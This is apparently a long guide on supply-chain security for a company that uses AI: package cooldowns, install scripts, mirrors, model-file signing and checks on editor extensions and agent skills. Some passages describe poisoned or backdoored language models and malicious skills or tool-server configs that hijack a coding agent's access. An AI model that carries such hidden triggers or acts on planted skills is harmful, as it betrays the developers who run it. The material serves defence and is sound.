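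PyPI's exposure time is nearly four times the 40 minutes that Dholakia and Jaff gave, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more convincing, partly because PyPI runs the registry. Its count of 119,000 downloads also fits the longer period better, since 119,000 in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, about 75% more than the usual rate for all LiteLLM versions together. FutureSearch's count could still be correct for the first 46 minutes, which would mean the unpinned share was about 60% during that time.

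A team that checked its old build logs for only the first 40 minutes could miss most of the period when the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM advised people to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is a safer range. A pipeline that built every two hours without a lock file would have fetched a malicious version at least once.

### How long to wait

A three-day cooldown is about 28 times as long as the compromised March versions of LiteLLM were available. The same attackers also compromised telnyx, which PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine.

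Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40, but so would a three-day one, because those 40 were all removed within two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

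| Malicious release | Time online | Effect of a three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocks it |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Blocks it |
| Slowest known removal in Santos-Grueiro's set | Up to 2.5 days | Blocks it, with half a day to spare |
| PyTorch's false torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Blocks it for the first three days only |

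Well-documented attacks may be the ones that people noticed quickly. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious npm versions with a published security advisory. The advisory appeared within a day for 76% of them, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Advisories often come out after the registry has removed the package, so a cooldown of the same length would probably block a higher share. But some malware stays up for weeks. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks lasted less than a week.

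For the example company, a seven-day delay is a better default than a three-day one. It would have stopped the false PyTorch package, and waiting four more days makes little difference to an ordinary update. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that seven days was also the usual choice among early adopters of the delay setting in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates.

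A cooldown also works well with a provenance check. The package manager pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a version with weaker publication evidence than an earlier version of the same package. On its own, this policy flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied. But it flagged all five that outlasted a one-day cooldown or had no known removal time, so the two controls together would have stopped every release in the set. The cooldown is the more robust of the two, because an attacker who knew about the policy could have evaded it in 15 of the 17 cases by adding evidence.

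The policy also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A company that makes an exception for such a fix should name the exact version, because exempting the whole package would also let in any later malicious release.

### Getting the setting onto every machine

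OpenAI began introducing a minimum age for packages after the Axios attack at the end of March 2026. Six weeks later, the TanStack worm reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was still rolling out the new settings in phases, and neither device had received the ones that would have prevented the download.

The worm took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them and told Mac users to update by June 12. OpenAI had now had to replace the certificate for its Mac apps twice in about six weeks.

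OpenAI was also deploying software to check the provenance of new packages. That probably would not have helped here, because TanStack's malicious releases carried valid provenance, but requiring packages to be even one day old before installation would have. Phasing in this requirement is reasonable because it can break builds. Machines that can reach signing keys and private repositories should get it first, and someone should keep a list of the machines still waiting.

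A cooldown set in a project's files is easy to bypass by accident. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* points out that a developer who installs one package outside the project gets the newest version. PyPI therefore recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine, which pip and uv both allow. pipx, a tool that installs Python programs, also has a machine-wide setting, described in its *Dependency cooldown* page.

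The running survey in *package managers need to cool down* lists support for dependency cooldowns in pip, uv, Poetry, npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun. Across all the tools it covers, the option has at least fourteen different names. Conda, which many machine-learning teams use, has only an open proposal, although the compatible tool Mamba has added the option. The survey found no discussion of the feature for Maven or Gradle, so teams using those tools have to rely on their update tool or on a mirror.

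Some of the settings behave differently from what their names suggest:

- pnpm now has a one-day cooldown by default, but it will still install a newer version if no older one fits. In recent releases, setting the period explicitly makes it strict.
- For GitHub actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the tagged commit. An action whose commit is 100 days old passes a seven-day cooldown even if its owner released it yesterday.
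- pip can take a fixed date or a number of days. A fixed date makes builds repeatable, but only a number of days keeps excluding the newest releases as time passes.

### Whether a cooldown delays security fixes

A cooldown delays urgent repairs as well as malicious releases, so a rule without exceptions would leave users exposed to known vulnerabilities for days. PyPI therefore says that teams should combine a cooldown with vulnerability scanning.

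Dependabot applies its default three-day cooldown only to ordinary updates. If a published advisory names a vulnerable version, Dependabot proposes the fixed version immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown automatically if the version in use has an advisory against it. Users of pip or uv can override the cooldown for a single installation.

These exceptions depend on an advisory, so the worst case for a cooldown is a vulnerability that a maintainer fixes without announcing it. The update tool treats the release as routine and holds it, which leaves users waiting while attackers study the release for the flaw it fixed, as LiteLLM now expects them to do.

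Most delays in fixing vulnerabilities have other causes. Liu and colleagues found that half of the vulnerabilities in packages used by language-model projects had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months, and that only 17.3% of the projects had merged any change related to a vulnerability. A week's wait adds little to delays that long, but it could matter a great deal for the gateway, which faces the internet. The example company should name a person who can approve an urgent update to the gateway, and should read the security announcements for its most exposed packages directly.

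### Whether anyone finds malware if everyone waits

The essay on free-riding objects to cooldowns on moral and practical grounds. It argues that a cooldown works because people without one install the bad release first and suffer for it, and that if everybody waited, nobody would notice the malware until the waiting period ended. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) also doubts that cooldowns solve the problem of malicious packages and concedes only that they are easy to adopt.

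The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection. A user made the first report to PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). PyPI received the report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The attack became visible because a bug made the malware start copies of itself without limit. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have stayed up for much longer.

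Other cases suggest the opposite. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) credits an automated package scanner with detecting the TanStack attack. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells that scanner, but the account is consistent with how quickly the attack was discovered. Scanners download and examine new releases whether or not anyone else installs them, so a cooldown gives them time to detect malicious code before users install it. PyPI also quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from people it trusts.

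Scanners will miss some malware, particularly code that stays inactive until a set date or until it reaches a certain company's network. Early victims might not notice such code either. The objection is therefore strongest for malware that scanners miss but that causes obvious trouble when it runs, as the LiteLLM versions did.

So far, few projects delay their dependency updates. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories with a Dependabot configuration, about 9%, had adopted its cooldown by the end of April 2026. That share will have grown since Dependabot made a three-day cooldown the default.

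The essay proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before serving it to the public. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the real maintainers would get a notice about any release they hadn't made. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A delay at the registry is better than millions of separate settings because it also protects people who have never heard of a cooldown. However, someone would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait, and registries like PyPI have small staffs. An individual company can't wait for registries to adopt this, and it loses nothing by setting its own cooldown in the meantime.

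### Code that runs during installation or at startup

Tensorlake sells a service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments called sandboxes. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports that on October 8, 2026, researchers found malware in version 0.5.144 of the npm package that developers use to connect to the service. The malware ran on a developer's own computer or build server when the developer installed the package. The sandbox had not failed, but it offered no protection there.

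Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the package used a preinstall hook, a script that npm runs before it finishes installing. The script could run without the developer starting an agent or even using the package. Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, so almost any cooldown would probably have kept it out.

A company that buys a sandbox for its agents still has to protect the machines where people install the sandbox's software. It can install and test new packages in a separate container that holds no cloud or publishing credentials. It can also stop packages from running scripts during installation, using a setting in npm or pnpm's default since version 10, which blocks such scripts in dependencies. Some packages need a script to compile code for the local machine, so the company would allow those by name.

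In Python, a package in the prebuilt "wheel" format has no installation script, but a package in source form can run code while pip builds it. A team can tell pip to accept only wheels. That setting doesn't cover `.pth` files, such as the one used in LiteLLM 1.82.8. These files sit among the installed packages and can contain code that runs every time Python starts.

| Malicious release | When its code ran | Would blocking installation scripts have helped? |
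|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Before installation finished | Yes |
| keyv, August 2026 | Before installation finished | Yes |
| Mistral's npm packages, May 2026 | Before installation finished | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | While npm prepared an extra package from GitHub | Yes, if the block covers packages from GitHub |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8, March 2026 | Whenever Python started | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, March 2026 | When a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server | No |
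| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | When a program loaded the package | No |

The details for TanStack and Mistral come from The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). According to Endor Labs, the keyv releases had valid provenance, so blocking scripts would have stopped an attack that a signature check let through. AsyncAPI shows how easily attackers can adapt, since code that runs when a program loads the package will run on any machine that uses it.

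*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, by Mozilla.ai, which makes a gateway that competes with LiteLLM, recommends searching Python installations for `.pth` files that contain code. A few of these files come from legitimate packages, so a team should record the ones it expects and examine any new one. The guide also suggests comparing important packages with their public source code, which would have exposed the malicious code in the March versions of LiteLLM.

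### Internal mirrors and dependency confusion

A company can enforce all of these rules in one place by running a mirror, a server that developers and build jobs must use to fetch packages. The mirror serves only versions that somebody has approved or that have passed the waiting period. The rules then also cover one-off installations and tools that have no cooldown setting. In effect, the company runs the upload queue that public registries lack. The community-run Ruby server gem.coop offers a public version, in beta, with a 48-hour delay.

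A badly configured private server can introduce dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of the private package with the same name. PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning library, published its nightly test builds through its own package index. The builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which existed on that index but not on PyPI, the public Python index. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. PyTorch's installation instructions made pip search both indexes, and pip installed the attacker's package.

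PyTorch warned Linux users who had installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and December 30. The stable releases were not affected. The attacker didn't need to steal a credential or change PyTorch's code, because anyone could register the dependency's name on PyPI. PyTorch then renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could claim the new name.

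A lock file with hashes from PyTorch's own index would have blocked the false package, but people who install nightly builds want new code every day and are unlikely to use one. A more general fix is to specify which index each private package comes from. pip gives no index priority and normally installs the highest version it finds, while uv by default stops at the first index that has the package name. A company with internal packages should configure its mirror never to look for their names on a public registry, and should register those names there if it can. Package names invented by coding agents are a separate problem, because they belong to no real project until an attacker registers them.

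A mirror can keep serving a malicious package after the public registry has removed it, so someone has to delete the mirror's copy as well. If approving a new package takes a week, developers will bypass the mirror. For a small team, a lock file and a machine-wide cooldown give most of a mirror's protection with much less work.

The example company could begin with the jobs that build and publish its gateway and extension. Those jobs use a stable set of packages, and a malicious package could reach every customer. The company can block their access to public registries, so that a misconfigured build fails instead of fetching unapproved code. Developers' laptops need a wider choice of packages, so the mirror can admit anything older than seven days for them without manual approval.

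## Signing and checking model files

The example company's mirror can hold its downloaded model as well as its packages. The model is a folder of files, some of which may run code when loaded, so the company has to check both what the files can do and who published them.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many PyTorch models are saved with pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call Python functions that have nothing to do with the model. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run code on any machine that loads it without restrictions. Joblib, a common tool for saving smaller models, also relies on pickle, and its documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources.

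Some repositories also include their own loader scripts. A publisher may add these when a new model design needs Python code that isn't yet in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. Transformers runs the scripts only if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The scripts may come from someone the developer doesn't know, and they can do harm even if the weights are harmless.

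Keras, another machine-learning library, has a safe mode that blocks arbitrary code during loading, but a developer can turn it off. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores the model's computation along with its weights, so an attacker can hide harmful operations in the computation.

### What formats, scanners and isolation each prevent

A weight-only format such as safetensors stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. It has no instructions for rebuilding objects, so loading the file can't run code the way loading a pickle can.

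| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only format | Code hidden in the weights file | Loader scripts, and bad behaviour learned in training |
| Malware scanning | Code that the scanner recognises | New or disguised code, and bad behaviour learned in training |
| Isolated loading | Access to credentials and other systems | Code that runs inside the isolated environment and can change the model's answers |

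Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, suspicious pickle files and leaked secrets, and also shows results from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Scanning is useful because it happens before anyone loads the file. But researchers have built pickle files that get past the scanners, so a clean result is weak evidence that a file from an unknown publisher is safe.

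The protection that isolation provides depends on what the isolated environment can reach. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes tests in which Palo Alto Networks deployed models containing hidden code on two cloud platforms. On Google's Vertex AI, the code reached a dedicated container with limited scope. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, it obtained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model, which gave the researchers initial access to the customer's Azure environment.

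The example company should accept only weight-only files and refuse remote loader scripts. If it needs a model that comes with a script, it can review the script and copy it into its own repository, so that the publisher's later changes don't affect it. If a model exists only as a pickle, it can convert the file once in a container with no credentials or network access, because conversion requires loading the pickle.

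### How far flagged models have spread

Few developers seem to take these precautions. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged as of January and searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for fine-tuned descendants, Spaces (web applications that Hugging Face hosts), and software packages from the matching repositories.

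| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A name in a repository doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. The most frequently referenced model, with 976 mentions, is a Hugging Face test model that developers use mainly in automated tests. The count also misses some real uses, because a search for exact names can't find a name that a program assembles while running.

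The second part of the study is more informative because it examines how code uses the models. Nguyen and colleagues took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They converted each file into a graph of its data and control flow, then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Where the code tested a condition before loading a model, the test served a practical purpose, such as selecting which model to use or checking whether a copy was already on disk.

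They then compared the loading code with the specific flaws reported for the models. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw. Of these, 533 involved pickle or similar formats:

- 272 used functions that, by the study's account, offer no safeguard against such files.
- 261 used functions that have a safeguard, but the developer had left it out or switched it off.

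Another 48 places explicitly allowed remote code.

The figure of 261 probably overstates the current danger. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has restricted what a pickle can do by default, so leaving out the setting is mainly a problem on older versions. The flags also come from an automated scanner, and a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The lack of any hash check is still a serious finding, since developers have had such checks for ordinary packages for years.

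### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A signature lets a user detect files that somebody has changed since the publisher signed them. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format for whole models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with any model format and has five steps:

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer. It can hash a very large file in portions to save time.
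2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key or certificate.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
5. The user's tool verifies the signature, checks that the signer is the one the user expected, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

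*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature covers the whole list. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures and could end up with files from mismatched versions. An attacker could, for example, combine an old tokenizer with new weights, and every signature would still be valid.

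Users have to get the expected signer's identity from somewhere other than the download. IBM publishes the email identity that signs its Granite models, and users enter it when they run the check. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives instructions for fetching the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the model. Someone who controlled NGC could replace both the model and the certificate, so a careful customer would save the first certificate and compare later copies with it.

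### A three-file example

Suppose the company downloads a model published as three files. The company's policy accepts only signatures from `release@lab.example`. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Item | Expected | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | `release@lab.example` | `test@lab.example` | **Fail**: unexpected signer |
| `config.json` | 3f9a | 3f9a | Pass |
| `tokenizer.json` | b27c | e810 | **Fail**: altered |
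| `model.safetensors` | 71d4 | 71d4 | Pass |
| `loader.py` | Not in the manifest | 0c5e | **Fail**: added |

The signer alone is enough reason for the company to reject the model. The expected hashes come from the manifest, so they are only as trustworthy as the person who signed it. If an attacker had changed the files and then signed a new manifest, every hash would match and the signer's identity would be the only evidence of tampering. A tool that accepts any valid signature would approve that model.

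The altered tokenizer could change the text that reaches the model, even though the weights are intact. The added script is probably more dangerous because it could run code. A tool that checked only the three listed files would miss the script. The check in IBM's instructions ignores Git's housekeeping files but requires that nobody has added, removed or modified any other file.

CoSAI allows users to verify only the files they need, which saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. A company that does this should copy the verified files into an empty folder and load the model from there, so that the loader can't read any unverified files.

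A missing signature has to count as a failure too. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature beside the model. A system that only warns about a missing signature does not protect against that attacker.

Checking a large model can add little time if the hashes are computed during the download. In Kliukovkin's measurements, downloading 140 gigabytes without hashing took 37 minutes. Computing the hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, but computing them afterwards added about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again. CoSAI recommends checking after the download and ideally again just before loading. The second check matters most where other programs can write to the disk that holds the model.

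### What a valid signature leaves unknown

If every check in the table had passed, the company would know that the expected identity had signed exactly these files, but not what data the publisher trained on or whether the publisher had the right to use that data.

The model could also contain hidden behaviour from its training, such as giving harmful answers when a prompt includes a certain phrase. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. Signing lets the company confirm that the model it deploys is the one it tested, but it doesn't reveal hidden behaviour.

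Someone may also have compromised the signer. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious October release, and a model publisher's pipeline could likewise sign a malicious model. A publisher that signs through Sigstore can catch this only if someone monitors the public log for unexpected signatures. An insider could also change the model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

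Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage could replace a model with an earlier version that has a known fault, or with a different model from the same publisher, and the signature check would still pass. The company's policy should therefore name the model and version as well as the signer.

Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who verify the signature against the right identity. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates this risk. Even users who verify the signature correctly can receive an outdated model.

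### Account names and exact revisions

Most developers identify a model by its name on the hub, which combines the account name and the model name. Hugging Face lets anyone register an account name after its owner deletes the account. Saraf and Balassiano reported in September 2025 that an attacker could take over such a name and upload a malicious model under the old model name, which programs would then download.

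If the owner deleted the account along with its models, downloads fail until an attacker recreates the model, so users may notice that something is wrong. If the owner first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and users have no reason to update it. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code starts downloading the attacker's model.

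The researchers found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. On each platform, they registered one of the names, uploaded their own model and gained access to the system that ran it. They also found that thousands of open-source repositories, and several models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, referred to names an attacker could claim. A customer who chose a model from a cloud provider's catalogue could have received an attacker's version without visiting Hugging Face.

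Google received a report of this flaw in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That should catch most cases, but if someone re-registers a name between scans, it may no longer look abandoned. Giving each account a permanent identifier would be a stronger fix, as it was for a similar flaw in npm's trusted publishing.

Users can protect themselves by pinning the model to an exact revision, which on Hugging Face means a Git commit. Code that requests a model only by name gets the newest version. Adding the full commit hash makes the request return that version or an error. An attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the original commit, so the download should fail. Pinning to a branch or tag name doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can create one with the same name.

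Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, but nothing enforces it. The company should search its code for every model name, including default settings and example notebooks, where Saraf and Balassiano also found abandoned names. For the model it ships to customers, the company should keep its own verified copy, which also protects it if the publisher deletes the original.

### Fine-tuned models, adapters and quantised copies

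A signature covers exact bytes, so the publisher's signature no longer applies once somebody changes the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights and produces a new model. CoSAI says whoever fine-tunes a model should sign the result and link the new signature to the original.

An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a program applies to a base model when it loads. The base model's signature still covers the base model, but it does not cover the adapter or show how the two behave together. The company needs to verify and pin both, then test the combination.

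Publishers supply the Hub's records of a model's ancestry, and these records are incomplete. In the October study, 3,765 of the flagged models declared a parent, and 57 of those had a parent that was also flagged. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the scanners had not examined most of the 24. Someone who downloads a descendant doesn't see a warning posted on the original model's page.

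Many people run quantised copies of models, which are lower-precision versions that fit on smaller machines. The person who makes the copy often has no connection to the original publisher. Their signature on the copy doesn't prove that it came from the original weights. The only direct way to prove that is to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could repeat the conversion of a model's original weights into GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 contained usable files, but none of these recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software and settings used was missing.

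The figure of zero sounds worse than it is. GGUF has no field for those settings, so no file could have passed that part of the test. Liu and Tsai also tried the conversion themselves on eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one file exactly. They then added two missing details, and reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary Intel-type processor:

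- **The precision of each part of the model.** Publishers often keep some parts at higher precision than the format's name suggests.
- **A compiler setting for rounding.** It controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. The difference is tiny, but it can change the stored numbers.

With that rounding setting fixed, two different types of processor produced identical files in the main test. Fixing it made almost no difference to quality on the one model tested for this. A company that quantises its own model could therefore check the conversion with a second build, though this can't verify the training.

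The calibration file records which weights matter most, and some conversions use it to determine where to save space. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. The publisher should therefore distribute the original file and include its hash in the signed record.

Repeating the conversion won't expose an attack hidden in the original weights. Researchers have made models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. An untampered conversion of such a model reproduces the attack exactly, so the company has to run its safety and quality tests on the quantised copy that customers will use.

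For its own copy, the company's signed record should contain:

- the original repository, commit hash and manifest hash
- the hash of any adapter or calibration file
- the conversion tool's version and build settings
- the precision of each part of the model
- the hash of the finished copy

### Who signs models and who checks them

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models across the major hubs. The known examples suggest that only a few publishers sign their models so far and that automatic checking is rarer.

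| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Has signed all the models it publishes on NGC since March 2025 |
| IBM | Signs Granite models, as an experimental feature |
| Kaggle | Has tested automatic signing during upload |
| Hugging Face | Scans files, but signature checks are not among the security measures listed for it in 2025 |
| KServe, software for running models on servers | Has a proposal to check signatures before a model starts |

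NVIDIA marks signed models with a badge, but the badge shows only that a signature exists. Customers still have to download the signature and verify it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that hubs could verify signatures at upload and display the result, so that users could either rely on the hub or check for themselves.

OpenSSF describes the Kaggle test as a way to sign models without changing how people upload them. This would greatly increase the number of signed models, but each signature would cover a model only from the upload onward. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) note in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs give no indication of whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A hub that signs whatever it receives would still not show this, and would also sign a model that an attacker uploaded from a stolen account.

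Kliukovkin reports that users still have to check signatures manually when a model starts. If a company packages the model as a container image and refers to it by hash, existing container approval tools can in principle check it before it runs, although some need extra configuration. They don't check model files that the server downloads from a hub or cloud storage, because the tools finish running before the download begins.

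Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, still under review in July 2026, would put the check inside the component that downloads models. Red Hat ships a separate tool that can verify a model before the main program starts, but only for deployments an operator selects. Until such checks are standard, the example company has to add verification to its own deployment scripts and stop the launch if the check fails.

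### Proposals for signed training records

CoSAI and Sharif both propose signed records that would give users more information about how a model was made. Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted or endorsed it. The comparison uses the first version, from March 2026. A revised version followed in August.

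| | CoSAI | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Any party can sign a claim about a model, and users decide whose claims to trust | A continuous chain of signed records runs from the training data to each answer |
| Training data | A claim about the process and its inputs | One hash that represents every training document |
| Derived models | A new signature linked to the earlier one | A record for quantised copies, with the error in each layer |
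| Models used over the internet | Not the main focus | A signature on every answer |
| Available tools | OMS for basic signing | The draft defines its own formats |

CoSAI describes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and the third kind can state any other property, such as a test score. CoSAI also sets out three levels of adoption. The first is a signature on the model itself, the second links the signatures of related models, and the third adds detailed records that a company's systems can check automatically against its policies.

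Sharif is more specific about training data. The developer hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. The developer can later prove that a particular document was included without revealing the others. The record for the weights includes the hash of the training record, and each later record includes the hash of the one before it.

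The chain doesn't prove that a model was trained on the listed documents. A developer could sign a list of clean, licensed documents and train on something else, because nothing in the record ties the list to the training run. The method can also show that a document was on the list but not whether one was absent, which a copyright owner or security auditor may most want to know. The draft's sample record includes a field stating that all the data is licensed, but users have to trust the developer that this is true.

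Liu and Tsai note that its record for quantised copies identifies the conversion tool by hash but doesn't describe how to build an equivalent tool on another machine, and doesn't require the calibration file. The record relies partly on limits for the error in each layer, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, a targeted edit to a model evaded statistical checks of this general kind.

The signature on each answer is meant for models that customers use over the internet, which OMS can't cover. Under the draft, the provider would sign each answer together with the hash of the weights that supposedly produced it. A dishonest provider could still run a cheaper model and sign its answer together with the wrong hash. The draft includes a hardware record that could make this harder, if the customer trusts the hardware and checks the record. Otherwise, the customer still has a signed statement to use as evidence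 if the deception is discovered.

CoSAI says more openly that its proposal depends on the signer's honesty. It expects users to stop trusting an identity that has made false claims, which works better for large, well-known publishers than for an anonymous account that can start again under another name. The proposal is also easier to adopt now, since the company can sign its quantised model with existing OMS tools. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, those tools did not yet support signed provenance, which was planned for a later release, so a company that wanted to include training or conversion details had to keep them in a separate signed file.

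## Admitting extensions, skills and packages chosen by coding agents

The example company can keep its own copy of a model and choose when to replace it, but its programmers have less control over their editor extensions, which often update themselves. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, Claude Code automatically updates itself and its editor extensions. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours.

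### What an extension, a skill or a tool server can do

An extension runs as a program inside the editor, usually with the same access to files and the network as the person using it. A skill may contain only text, but the agent that loads it can act on that text. Unit 42 warns that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, command shell and logged-in sessions without exploiting any software flaw.

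A tool server, or MCP server, runs on the developer's machine or on someone else's. The editor finds its servers through a configuration file, which often sits in the project's repository, so anyone who can edit that file may be able to run code on a colleague's laptop. BeyondMachines' *Cursor IDE vulnerability enables persistent code execution through AI plugin trust bypass* describes a 2025 flaw of this kind. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, and the advisory recommends that teams review these files as thoroughly as critical code.

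### What the marketplaces check

Microsoft allows only its own products to use the Visual Studio Marketplace, so Cursor, Windsurf and other editors derived from VS Code rely on Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs. Open VSX has more than 10,000 extensions from over 6,500 publishers, according to the foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026).

| Marketplace | What it distributes | Known checks |
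|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Marketplace | Extensions | Malware scan of each upload, a second scan soon after publication, and periodic scans of everything |
| Open VSX | Extensions | Since March 2026, checks for impersonation, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns, with suspicious uploads held for review |
| skills.sh | Skills | Audit results from security firms, shown beside the skill |
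| ClawHub | Skills | Results from VirusTotal and from ClawHub's own scanner |
| npm and PyPI | Packages, including many tool servers | No review of a first upload |

The description of the extension checks comes from The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Mandates Pre-Publish Security Checks for Open VSX Extensions* (2026), which does not mention either marketplace requiring a developer signature.

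Scanning misses some obviously malicious extensions. In November 2025, Microsoft's marketplace accepted an extension openly described as uploading and encrypting the user's files, according to The Hacker News' *Vibe-Coded Malicious VS Code Extension Found with Built-In Ransomware Capabilities* (2025). Microsoft removed it a day later.

Open VSX's impersonation check also has gaps. Between July 26 and August 1, 2026, someone uploaded 77 extensions from unrelated accounts, using the names and descriptions of real ones. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) reports that most sent out little more than the machine's name. Nineteen also sent details of the open repository and the build system, which would help an attacker choose targets.

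An extension name that is safe on one marketplace may belong to someone else on another. Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but some of those names were unclaimed on the Open VSX marketplace. *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Koi claimed one of them with a harmless placeholder, which drew at least 500 installs. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed their recommendations. One user describes the same weakness in *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, reporting that Cursor replaced a trusted VS Code extension with a malicious one with the same name while importing the user's old setup. That report appears to be unconfirmed.

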